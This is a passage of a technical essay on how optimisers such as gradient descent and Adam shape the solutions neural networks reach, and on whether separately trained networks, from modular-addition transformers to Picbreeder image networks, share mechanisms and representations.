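Linear regression, where the network is a single weighted sum w·x and the loss is the squared error, also has a simple implicit bias. Suppose the only training example is x = (1, 2), with target 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit it, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). The gradient is always a multiple of x, so gradient descent can only add multiples of (1, 2) to the starting weights. If it starts at (0, 0), it ends at (1, 2), the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. If it starts at (2, −1), it ends at (3, 1).

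With more examples, every gradient is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the run ends at the solution closest to its starting point. If it starts at zero, this is the minimum-norm solution. This result requires an exact solution to exist and a learning rate small enough for the run to converge.

Classification with a logistic loss has no finite solution, for the same reason as the softmax loss described earlier. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) reports that Soudry and colleagues (2018) proved that if a linear classifier can label every training example correctly, gradient descent makes its weights grow without limit, while their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example.

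The starting weights don't affect the limit, but training may take a very long time to get close to it because the weights grow only as the logarithm of the number of steps. If the example (1, 2) belongs to the positive class and the classifier has no bias, the maximum-margin direction is (1, 2). A run that starts at (2, −1) with a learning rate of 1 has weights of about (5.1, 5.2) after a million steps, still far from that direction.

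Lyu and Li (2019) extended the result to homogeneous networks, such as deep ReLU networks without biases. In these networks, multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Once gradient descent has fitted all the training examples well enough, the weights approach directions that satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum margin but may not give the largest possible margin. A language model that sees each text only once never fits all its data, so neither margin theorem applies to it.

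### How Adam differs

Adam's rescaling, described earlier, largely cancels the size of each weight's gradient. Sign descent is an idealised version of Adam that moves every weight by the same amount, using only the sign of its gradient to choose the direction. In the regression example, it moves the weights from (0, 0) to (1.67, 1.67). This solution has a larger sum of squares than (1, 2), but its largest weight is smaller. In the two-weight network, sign descent keeps a − b constant while both weights are positive, so a run from (2, 0.1) ends near (2.33, 0.43).

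In classification, sign descent also maximises a margin, but with the size of the weights measured by the largest one. Earlier work suggested that Adam behaves similarly late in training, but *Watch Your Step* (2026) proves that this isn't always true, even for linear networks with one neuron per layer. For some learning-rate schedules, including a constant rate in networks with more than two layers, no single measure of weight size describes the solutions Adam reaches. Under an extra assumption about its gradients, Adam still maximises a margin in these cases, but which margin depends on the path each run takes.

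Adam can also lead to a different function than gradient descent does. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) describes a model that multiplies two weight matrices to recover a 40 × 40 matrix from limited measurements. From small initial weights, gradient descent tends to find a matrix of low rank, one with few independent rows. After 20,000 steps, optimisers that depend on the choice of coordinates, as Adam does, had reached matrices of higher rank and recovered the true matrix less well.

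The two-weight network suggests why. Two copies start at a = b = 0.01, one with a target of ab = 1 and the other with a target of ab = 0.1. Gradient descent makes small weights grow exponentially, at a rate proportional to the target. By the time the first product reaches 0.9, the second has grown only from 0.0001 to about 0.0003. In a matrix, strong patterns therefore emerge while weak ones are still near zero. Under sign descent, all the weights grow at the same speed, so weak patterns aren't delayed in this way.

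In the experiments of *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, networks trained with Adam-type methods depended less on the scale of their initial weights than networks trained with SGD. Adam therefore doesn't always preserve more of the starting point than gradient descent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that any claim about an optimiser's bias is incomplete unless it specifies the network's parametrisation and normalisation.

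### Why some coordinates stand out in transformers

The result of gradient descent doesn't depend on the choice of axes in weight space. If someone rotates the space, trains a network and then undoes the rotation, the result is the same as without the rotation. With Adam, the result can change. In the regression example, if we rotate the axes so that the input (1, 2) lies along the first one, the second weight has no gradient. Sign descent then reaches the point that was (1, 2) on the old axes, instead of the (1.67, 1.67) it reached before.

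The difference matters for transformers because rotating the residual stream leaves the function unchanged. Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers a few coordinates of the stream take values up to 20 times larger than any others, even though the architecture gives no individual coordinate a special role and large values should therefore be spread over many of them.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million weights and a stream 1,280 numbers wide. They measured kurtosis, the average fourth power of the coordinates' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. A vector that points in a random direction has coordinates that look like draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. If instead 1,279 coordinates have size 1, about half of them negative, and one has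 size 20, the kurtosis is about 73. The model's kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the stream. The large values were therefore aligned with the coordinate axes.

They then tested possible causes:

- LayerNorm depends slightly on the coordinates. They replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that doesn't, and the large values remained.
- Rounding errors might favour some coordinates. They rotated all the matrices of the trained model, and the loss barely changed.
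- Rounding might still matter during training. They trained new models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, and the kurtosis of the stream was almost exactly 3.

In the last experiment, one model used the same rotation at every layer, and its large values reappeared in the coordinates the layers computed in. When each layer had a different rotation, the effect was very small, so it seems to build up across layers that share coordinates.

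Adam was the most likely remaining cause because it rescales each weight separately. But Elhage and colleagues reached this conclusion only by elimination and didn't train a model without Adam. Caples and Neuhaus later did, in a post on the forum LessWrong titled *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained a model with 12 million weights on children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD and momentum. Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This was one small model, but the result agrees with the earlier experiments and makes Adam the likely cause. How Adam produces the alignment is still unclear.

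Shalizi suggests that a unit may represent one face because of luck in the optimiser's initial weights. The large coordinates in the residual stream appear consistently in models trained with Adam, so luck alone doesn't explain them. The task doesn't require them either, because the SGD model reached the same loss without them.

### Weight decay and gradient noise

Weight decay shrinks the squares of both weights in the two-weight network by the same proportion, so the difference a² − b² decays towards zero and the weights approach equal size. With the learning rate of 0.001 and decay coefficient of 0.1 used earlier, about 14% of the difference is left after 10,000 steps. Among all solutions with ab = 1, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the smallest sum of squares.

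Weight decay pushes a ReLU neuron towards the scale at which the sum of the squares of its incoming weights and bias equals the sum of the squares of its outgoing weights. For example, the neuron with incoming weight 3, bias −1 and outgoing weight 4 computes the same function as one with about 3.37, −1.12 and 3.56, which meets this condition. In an attention head, weight decay drives W_Q W_Qᵀ − W_K W_Kᵀ towards zero. Once it is zero, only rotations and reflections preserve both this balance and the function, which reduces the free dimensions of the queries and keys from 4,096 to 2,016 in a head of size 64. These calculations apply to gradient descent and are only a rough guide to AdamW, whose loss-driven steps can create an imbalance.

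Gradient noise can have a similar effect. Suppose the target in the two-weight network varies randomly around 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The error never settles at zero, so every step keeps shrinking a² − b². At a learning rate of 0.1, this difference shrinks by a little over 1% per step on average, and less than 1% of it is left after 500 steps.

In larger networks, noise comes from the random choice of batches. *Same Error, Different Function* cites Ziyin and colleagues (2025), who show that this noise can select "noise-balanced" solutions. It also describes an approximation in which SGD with small steps behaves like gradient flow on the loss plus a penalty on the size of the batch gradients. In the two-weight network, the squared gradient is (ab − 1)²(a² + b²), so the penalty favours a small a² + b² as long as there is some error. The noise and the penalty both disappear if a network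 fits every training example exactly, but language models rarely do.

### Optimisers and the kind of solution reached

*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers judge optimisers too much by speed and should also choose them for the kind of solution they produce. One of its examples compares SGD and AdamW with Shampoo, which accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradients of others.

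The researchers trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits in three versions of the data, one after another, with the pixels scrambled differently in each. They started all three optimisers from the same initial weights and tuned each one's settings separately. Networks trained with Shampoo did best on average across the three versions at the end, because they had forgotten less of the earlier ones. Their hidden neurons' responses also varied in fewer directions. In another test, a network learned two digits at a time. With Adam it was accurate only on the last pair, while with Shampoo it retained some ability on earlier pairs.

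Powerpropagation, another example, deliberately slows optimisation. It replaces each weight θ with φ|φ|^(α−1), where α is greater than 1, and trains φ instead. For α = 2 and small steps, each weight moves in proportion to its own size, so a weight of 0.01 moves a hundred times more slowly than a weight of 1 with the same gradient. Many weights stay near zero, and deleting them reduces accuracy only slightly. Pascanu and colleagues point out that changing the optimiser directly would have the same effect. They accept that the correspondence works both ways, so a change of parametrisation might achieve whatever a change of optimiser does.

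The paper describes its examples as closer to thought experiments than to a new method, and the networks were tiny. But the differences in forgetting show that the optimiser can change how a network responds to further training, not just its score on the original task.

### Guessing weights at random

Researchers disagree about how much the optimiser contributes to good performance on new data. According to the volume hypothesis, solutions that generalise well take up much more of weight space than those that don't, so almost any method that fits the training data would probably find a good one.

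In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard and colleagues argued that SGD finds functions with roughly the probabilities that Bayesian sampling would give them, which depend on how much of weight space each function occupies. They trained between 10,000 and a million networks on the same data and counted how often each function appeared, treating two networks as the same function if they gave the same labels on a test set. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), Peleg and Hein objected that the approximation behind the comparison with Bayesian sampling requires infinitely wide networks.

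Chiang and colleagues (2023) removed the optimiser. Their "guess and check" method draws all the weights at random, tests whether the network fits the training data, and starts again if it doesn't. They reported that networks found this way generalised about as well as networks trained with SGD. A different method, making small random changes to the weights and keeping those that help, is equivalent to noisy gradient descent when the changes are small enough, as Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) showed in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*.

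Guess and check works only on tiny datasets. With two classes, a function that labels images at random has a 1 in 65,536 chance of labeling all 16 images in a set correctly, and about a 1 in 4 billion chance with 32 images.

Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, training or sampling 2,000 networks in each condition. When they drew the initial weights uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had done, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guessing averaged 82.8%. Such large weights produce large outputs, so the loss and gradients become tiny once the network classifies every training image correctly, and SGD practically stops. With a standard initialisation, SGD reached 96.3%. Guessing didn't improve, because rescaling a layer of their ReLU networks doesn't change which class scores higher.

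The guessed networks were still much better than the 50% expected by chance, so the architecture accounts for much of the success on this task. SGD reduced the error rate from about 17% to 4%. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from guessed networks that already fitted the training data, and it improved almost all of them.

Wider networks did better with SGD but not with guessing. Deeper networks did worse with guessing, and worse or no better with SGD. Chiang and colleagues had reported that width helps guessing too, but they compared networks with similar losses after dividing the outputs by a measure of weight size. Peleg and Hein show that using a different measure reverses that result.

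Theoretical results are also mixed. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies recovering a low-rank matrix from a few measurements. It proves that as the network gets wider, guess and check becomes no better than drawing weights without looking at the data, while earlier proofs show that gradient descent does well. In a wide two-layer linear network, each entry of the product matrix is a sum of many independent terms, and the entries become nearly independent of each other, so fitting some of them reveals almost nothing about the rest. With greater depth, however, guess and check improves until it is perfect, at least for linear networks with suitably normalised weights. Peleg and Hein observed the opposite effect of depth in image classifiers, so neither result gives a general rule about depth.

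Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, give conditions under which random solutions do generalise. Suppose a ReLU network of width w and depth d matches the true function closely, and someone draws a network of width W and depth D at random from all those that fit n examples. Apart from logarithmic factors, the probability of a wrong prediction on a new input is at most proportional to

wdWD/n

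The small network can fit inside the large one in a vast number of ways, because many spare weights hardly affect the output. For w = 5, d = 3, W = 100 and D = 10, the numerator is 15,000, while the large network has about 100,000 weights. The bound still grows with W, so it doesn't conflict with Alexander and colleagues' result.

Dataset size may explain some of the disagreement. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, estimated the accuracy of random solutions for networks with binary weights, using a sampling method that can handle more data than guess and check. The advantage of gradient-based training over random solutions generally shrank as the training set grew. If this also holds for ordinary networks, experiments with 16 images exaggerate the role of the optimiser.

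Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measured volume in a real language model. Starting from the trained weights of a 31-million-weight Pythia model, they moved in random directions and recorded how far they could go before the model's predictions changed by a KL divergence of 0.01. From these distances, they estimated the probability that a random draw from the initial distribution would land in this region as 1 in 10^360,000,000. That is nearly 12 decimal digits per weight. Renumbering the neurons makes little difference, since a layer of 1,024 neurons has only about 10^2,640 possible orders. The method tends to underestimate volumes by an unknown amount.

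A number this small doesn't refute the volume hypothesis, which concerns the relative sizes of good and bad solutions. To compare them, Scherlis and Belrose also trained an image classifier to do well on its training data and badly on other images. Its region was smaller than that of a normally trained classifier, as the hypothesis predicts. But because they deliberately trained it to generalise badly, the comparison doesn't show that volume is the reason ordinary training avoids such solutions.

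Scherlis and Belrose doubt that training samples weights in exact proportion to volume. They find it more plausible that volume determines which low-loss region a run reaches, while the optimiser affects where the run ends within that region. Volume cannot explain the large coordinates in the residual stream, because a rotated copy of a network has the same volume around it and, if the initial weights are all drawn from the same bell curve, is just as likely to be drawn.

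## Whether separately trained networks find the same mechanism

Implicit bias narrows the range of solutions that training reaches, so two separately trained networks may be more alike than the loss requires. This matters to interpretability researchers because, as the essay *How Do Selection Theorems Relate To Interpretability?* points out, they have to redo much of their work whenever a new network comes out, and even more when the architecture changes. If separately trained networks contained the same mechanisms, an explanation of one would carry over to the others.

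### Function, algorithm, representation and weights

Two networks can be the same at four levels:

- They have the same function if they give the same output for every input.
- They have the same algorithm if they go through the same steps from input to output, whichever neurons carry out each step.
- They have the same representation at some layer if that layer produces the same vectors for the same inputs, usually after correcting for a rotation or some other linear map.
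- They have the same weights if the numbers match, usually after correcting for renumbering and similar changes.

Networks with the same weights also match at the other three levels, but a match at one of those levels usually doesn't guarantee a match at another. A lookup table and a formula can compute the same function by different algorithms. Two networks with the same vectors in one layer can have different outputs, because the later layers may differ. And if some input is always zero in the data, the weights that multiply it can take any values without changing the vectors the network computes on that data.

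The algorithm can even change during a single training run while the training answers stay right. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe this as grokking. A network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones, then much later improves sharply on new ones.

### Adding on a clock face

Researchers have studied these levels most closely with modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. Clock arithmetic uses p = 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The task has only p² possible inputs, so researchers can test a network on all of them.

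Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, read an algorithm for this task from the weights of small transformers. It has three steps:

1. The network represents each number a by a point on a circle, (cos wa, sin wa). Here w = 2πk/p, and the whole number k is the frequency, which determines how far round the circle each successive number lies.
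2. It adds the angles of the two inputs by multiplying their coordinates, using the identities cos w(a+b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and sin w(a+b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos w(a+b)·cos wc + sin w(a+b)·sin wc, which equals cos w(a+b−c). This is largest when c is the right answer.

With p = 12 and k = 1, the inputs 10 and 3 have angles of 300° and 90°. Their sum is 390°, or 30° after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 1 on a clock. The answer 1 gets a score of 1, while its neighbours 0 and 2 each get 0.87.

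A larger p brings the scores of the right answer and the best wrong answer closer together. With p = 59 and one circle, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer always scores 0.994. Networks therefore use several circles with different frequencies and add up the scores. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a trained network that used frequencies of 3, 17 and 44. With these frequencies, the formula gives the right answer a score of 3 and the best wrong answer about 1.94. Nanda and colleagues found three to eight frequencies in the weights, activations and attention of their networks, and supported their account by removing parts of the networks and observing the effects.

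### The pizza variant

Zhong and colleagues call this algorithm the clock. They trained similar networks with p = 59 and found that some of them use another algorithm, which they call the pizza. It starts with the same circles, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The average is

cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The averages of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre of the circle. On the 12-hour clock, the average of 10 and 3 lies at 15°, and the average of 4 and 9 lies in the opposite direction, at 195°. Doubling either angle gives 30°, the position of 1. The points nearest to each line form two opposite slices, hence the name.

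To double the angle, a network can use the fact that |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. The approximation is crude (at 15° the two sides are 0.71 and 0.87), but it needs only absolute values, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value exactly. The final score for an answer c is approximately

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b−c)

The second factor is the clock's score, and the first shrinks when the inputs lie on opposite sides of the circle. For example, 1 and 7 average to the centre of a clock face, as do 2 and 8, so a single circle can't distinguish their sums. With p = 59 no two numbers are exactly opposite, but for the worst pairs the score falls to under 3% of its usual size. Other circles, where those numbers lie closer together, make up for this.

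Zhong and colleagues used this difference to determine which algorithm a network uses. They compared a transformer with ordinary attention to one with constant attention, which takes equal amounts from both inputs. In the pizza algorithm, the two embeddings (the vectors for the input numbers) affect the scores only through their sum, so the same small change to either embedding should affect the scores equally. The right answer's score should also depend on the difference between the inputs, and removing circles should hurt performance on some input pairs more than others.

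| Test | Ordinary attention | Constant attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the gradients for the two inputs (1 = identical) | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Spread of the right answer's score among pairs with the same difference, relative to its spread overall | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles | 100% | 91.4% |

The network with ordinary attention behaves as the clock formula predicts, and the one with constant attention behaves as the pizza formula predicts. For single circles isolated in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%.

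They then trained many networks with attention between ordinary and constant. Networks with weak attention mostly used the pizza and those with strong attention mostly used the clock, with a fairly sharp transition between them. In wider networks, the transition came at stronger attention. Some networks appeared to use the clock for some circles and the pizza for others. All the networks in this comparison answered every test question correctly.

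The comparison also excluded most of the trained networks. Only 34% of the successful one-layer transformers had embeddings that formed clean circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for transformers with two to four layers. In other networks, the embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers did not work out which algorithms those networks used.

Clock and pizza networks choose the same answers, but their scores differ, so they are not functionally equivalent in the strict sense. An observer can often tell them apart by their scores, but not by their chosen answers alone.

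### Why sine waves appear

Margins may explain why training leads to circles at all. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2024), Morwani, Edelman and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer and a squaring activation function. They proved that such a network reaches the largest possible margin, under a suitable measure of weight size, only if each neuron responds to a single frequency and the network as a whole uses every frequency.

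A short calculation suggests why. With p = 59 there are 29 different frequencies, since k and 59 − k give the same cosine. If a network adds the clock scores for all 29 frequencies, the right answer's total is 29 and every wrong answer's is exactly −0.5. The right answer's lead over the best wrong answer is then 1.02 per frequency, compared with about 0.35 for the three frequencies above and 0.006 for a single frequency.

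As described earlier, gradient descent tends towards large margins in networks of this type, though not always the largest. Together with the proof, this makes it likely that sine waves result from the task and the training method, not from chance. But real networks often use far fewer frequencies than the maximum margin requires. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) found that simple networks with one hidden layer learn all the frequencies. Networks that also learn an embedding for each number, or that have more layers, learn only a handful, and the researchers don't know why.

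### One algorithm or several

McCracken and colleagues argue that clocks, pizzas and the other published solutions all implement one abstract algorithm, a loose version of the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, one can add modulo 12 by adding modulo 3 and modulo 4 separately. For 10 + 3, the remainders modulo 3 are 1 and 0, which add to 1. The remainders modulo 4 are 2 and 3, which add to 5, or 1 modulo 4. The only number from 0 to 11 with remainder 1 in both cases is 1, so 10 + 3 is 1 modulo 12.

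A neuron whose response follows a sine wave can perform part of this calculation. Suppose the modulus is 66 and the neuron's response to the input a is cos(2π·11a/66). Adding 6 to a increases the angle by one full turn, so the response depends only on the remainder when a is divided by 6. It is positive for remainders of 0, 1 and 5. A set of all the numbers with the same remainder is called a coset.

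If the modulus is 67, which is prime, there are no such cosets, but adding 6 still turns the angle through 66/67 of a circle, so the neuron responds almost equally to 0, 6 and 12. McCracken and colleagues call a set of numbers linked by such steps an approximate coset. In their abstract algorithm, a network uses a few random frequencies, its neurons respond to approximate cosets that contain the answer, and the network adds up their responses.

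They also prove that a few random frequencies are enough to make the right answer very likely to score highest. With a modulus of 59, their formula implies that five frequencies give at least a 90% chance that the right answer outscores every wrong one by more than a tenth of its own score. With a modulus of a million, 13 are enough, because the required number grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew logarithmically.

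To test the account, the researchers trained ordinary networks and transformers with one to four layers and replaced the neurons' responses with fitted sine waves. Accuracy generally stayed at 100%. In the later layers of transformers, the fits needed waves in a + b as well as separate waves in a and b.

Whether clock and pizza count as the same algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes. McCracken and colleagues define an abstract algorithm as a template that leaves the low-level implementation open, and at that level their claim is well supported. A vague enough description would make any two successful networks the same, since both compute a remainder. The approximate-coset account is specific enough to rule out a lookup table and predict how many frequencies a new network will have.

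But the abstract description leaves out how the network combines the two inputs. The clock multiplies coordinates and the pizza takes absolute values, and this difference determines which questions a network gets wrong when circles are missing. Researchers therefore need the more detailed description to predict the effects of damage, but they can use the abstract one to decide what to look for in a new network.

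Even the detailed descriptions leave questions open. Zhong and colleagues place the clock's multiplication in the attention heads, but *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) places it in the MLP. That paper also points out that the evidence for angle doubling in the pizza came from listing the MLP's outputs for every possible input, which doesn't explain how its neurons produce them.

The networks without clean circles may be exceptions to the abstract algorithm too. Some of their embeddings trace Lissajous-like curves, which result from plotting waves of different frequencies against each other, so these networks may still use sine waves. Other embeddings form lines, which are harder to explain this way.

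McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on other operations with a similar structure, which mathematicians call groups, also use exact or approximate cosets. Stander and colleagues had found coset-based mechanisms in networks that learned to combine permutations. The groups between these two cases have not been tested.

### Equal functions with arbitrary representations

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes every solution to any task, rather than to a single task like modular addition, for two-layer linear networks. These networks compute W₂W₁x, where x is the input and W₁x is its hidden representation. As with an attention head's queries and keys, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the function unchanged for any invertible matrix Q, but changes the representation.

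Consider a network that returns two numbers unchanged and has two hidden neurons. If W₁ and W₂ are both the identity matrix, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have perpendicular hidden vectors. Another solution is

W₁ = [1 1; 0 0.1] and W₂ = [1 −10; 0 10]

where a semicolon separates the rows. The product W₂W₁ is still the identity, but the two hidden vectors are now (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), whose cosine is 0.995. A researcher who looked only at the hidden layer might conclude that the network treats the two inputs as practically the same, although its outputs for them are completely different.

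Braun and colleagues show how far this freedom extends, using a network that learned where items belong in a hierarchy. They found a solution that still produces optimal outputs even though its hidden vectors, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant.

They then asked which additional demands would tie the representation to the task:

- Low error on new data does not, because the error depends only on the product W₂W₁, however it is split between the two layers.
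- Robustness to random noise in the inputs does not either. It favours a small product W₂W₁, but again leaves the split open.
- Robustness to random noise in the weights does. An error in W₁ passes through W₂, and an error in W₂ multiplies the hidden vectors, so both need to be small.

Adding suitably scaled noise to the weights increases the loss by an amount proportional to the sum of the squared entries of the hidden vectors and W₂, plus a constant. In the example above, this sum is 4 for the identity solution and about 203 for the other. Solutions that minimise the sum can differ by a rotation or reflection of the hidden layer, but they all have the same dot products between hidden vectors. Minimising the sum of squared weights, as weight decay tends to do, also fixes these dot products, though not always at the same values as minimising the extra loss from noise.

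This offers one reason why separately trained networks might have similar representations even though the functions they compute don't require it. The theorems cover only linear networks and don't depend on how training reaches a solution. To test whether the same ideas apply beyond linear networks, Braun and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits. They then altered the networks without changing their function, by rescaling neurons, duplicating them, or adding neurons with outgoing weights of zero. As in the linear case, noise in the weights generally harmed the altered networks more than the originals, although duplicated neurons partly averaged out the noise.

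### Two networks that draw the same skull

In these experiments, the researchers deliberately constructed the unusual representations. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that reached the same outputs by very different routes. Each network draws one picture by taking a point's coordinates and its distance from the centre and outputting the colour there. The picture therefore shows the network's whole behaviour, and each hidden neuron's responses can be shown as a picture too.

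Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the program made random changes to the parents' networks to produce the next 15. These changes could alter weights or add neurons and connections. Users had no fixed target and often continued from pictures that other people had published. One line of breeding produced a picture of a skull.

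Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley converted the skull network into an ordinary layered network that performs exactly the same computation. They then trained the same architecture from new random weights, using gradient descent, to reproduce the skull. Training ran for 100,000 steps, each on the full grid of 256 × 256 points. The resulting picture looks identical to the original.

The hidden neurons of the two networks look very different. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, most neurons show irregular patches, and the two halves of the image match only at the output. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it computes the two halves separately, and entangled, because features that should be independent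 affect one another.

They tested this by varying one weight at a time and redrawing the picture. In the bred network, changing some single weights opens and closes the mouth or makes one eye wink, while most of the skull stays intact. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the picture and usually breaks its symmetry. Another bred network, which draws an apple, has a weight that swings the stem from side to side. The researchers chose the examples to show both types of network at their best, and published the full set.

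Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network would look just as orderly in coordinates other than individual neurons and weights, which are arguably arbitrary. Transforming each layer's responses into their principal components, the directions in which they vary most, made the trained network look only slightly more orderly. They also changed weights along random directions, which doesn't favour any choice of axes, and the difference between the networks remained. Networks with only ReLU neurons, instead of Picbreeder's mixture of sine waves and other functions, were also disorderly after training.

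The evidence is still limited, because the comparison covers only three pictures (a skull, a butterfly and an apple) and readers have to judge by eye whether a change is meaningful. Each trained network learned from only one picture, so nothing in its data showed that skulls in general are symmetric. A network trained on many skulls might represent the symmetry once and reuse it, but nobody had tried this when the paper appeared.

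The design also doesn't isolate gradient descent as the cause. Picbreeder networks start small and grow, and people choose which ones to breed. Woolley and Stanley (2011) ran the same breeding program without human selection to reproduce particular Picbreeder pictures, and got larger and less economical networks than the originals. Having a fixed target may therefore matter more than how the weights are changed.

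Robustness to weight changes may also be part of the explanation. Picbreeder users chose among networks whose weights had just been altered, so a network whose picture was easily ruined by small changes was less likely to have attractive descendants. The gradient training didn't disturb the weights in this way. Braun and colleagues' theorem suggests that this difference could matter, although it doesn't cover these networks.

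Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same defects. Their evidence is mostly odd failures in older models. GPT-3, for example, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, and they acknowledge that better answers don't show whether a model has one mechanism for addition or many. The skull experiment shows that a network can produce excellent outputs with disorderly internals, but it doesn't show how often this happens in models trained on far more varied data.

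*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) relates the problem to equivalence classes of representations. The classes are large if representations only need to produce the same outputs on ordinary data to count as the same. Also requiring the same response to interventions makes the classes smaller and can separate representations that previously counted as the same.

### Whether large models converge

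In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola propose that as models become larger and more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of the world, even when the models are trained on different kinds of data.

Roeder and colleagues' theorem about final layers and the growing agreement between seeds in larger language models make this plausible. But Nielsen and colleagues' counterexample shows that close predictions alone don't guarantee it.

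Measuring convergence is difficult too. One common method uses linear regression to predict one network's hidden vectors from another's. Braun and colleagues applied it to linear networks whose weights they moved at random among equally good solutions. Pairs that computed the same function scored slightly higher on average, but the type of solution affected the score more. When a network kept irrelevant information about its inputs, its hidden vectors predicted other networks' vectors well, even if the networks computed different functions.

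A layer's regression score can rise just because the layer has more dimensions. If it has at least as many dimensions as there are test items, and the items' vectors are linearly independent, regression can fit any target perfectly, including random numbers. Researchers can avoid this by fitting the regression on some items and testing it on others. Comparisons between small and large models need this or a similar correction before a rising score counts as convergence.

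Another method compares the similarities that each network assigns to pairs of items. Braun and colleagues found in simulations that this method gave stable results only when another constraint, such as minimizing the sum of squared weights, had already fixed those similarities. They also cite earlier work in which the conclusion depended on the choice of measure and researchers struggled to match even networks with identical architectures trained from different initial weights.

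These criticisms mean that a high similarity score is weak evidence of a shared function and even weaker evidence of a shared algorithm. They don't refute the hypothesis, because the simulations deliberately explored solutions that training might never reach, and the demands on large models are far more varied than those on a linear network.

Comparing embeddings does not reliably show whether two networks trained on modular addition use the same algorithm. A clock and a pizza with the same frequencies have the same circular embeddings, so the comparison would find a perfect match, although the clock multiplies and the pizza averages. Two clocks with p = 59, one using only frequency 3 and the other only frequency 17, follow the same steps, but the correlation between their embeddings is exactly zero. The clock and the pizza differed in how their output scores responded to changes in the inputs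 and to the removal of circles.

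## Which statements about weights survive a change to equivalent weights

Two networks with matching embeddings can use different algorithms, and two sets of weights with almost no numbers in common may implement the same computation. Anyone interpreting weights needs to know which of their features belong to the computation and which depend only on the choice among equivalent weights.

A claim about what a network computes should stay true if functionally equivalent weights replace the originals. If the claim is true of one set of weights and false of the other, its truth depends on something besides what the network computes. For example, the network f(x) = abx returns its input unchanged whether its weights are a = 10 and b = 0.1 or a = b = 1. The claim that it returns its input unchanged therefore passes this test. The claim that the first weight multiplies the input by ten fails, because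 it is true only of the first pair of weights. A false claim can also pass if it is false of both sets of weights.

The rule is too strict for claims about algorithms, because "this network adds angles" may be true of only one of two networks that compute the same function. A claim about an algorithm should still survive changes that don't alter the steps of the computation, such as renumbering neurons, rescaling them, or changing the coordinates inside an attention head. Whether a change alters the steps is partly a matter of definition, as it was for the clock and the pizza.

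### Training, pruning, noise and rounding

One objection to the rule is that equivalent networks can respond differently when people train them further, delete their small weights, or round their weights to save memory. The table compares what two equivalent settings of the two-weight network multiply their input by after such changes.

| Treatment | From (1, 1) | From (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
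| One Adam step towards a target of 0, learning rate 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Deleting every weight smaller than 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Rounding each weight to the nearest quarter | 1 | 0 |
| Adding noise of standard deviation 0.1 to each weight | 1 ± 0.14 | 1 ± 1.00 |

These differences matter if the purpose of reading weights is practical. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach other practical goals. One application it lists is predicting what a model will learn in further training. For that prediction, the size of a single weight can be informative.

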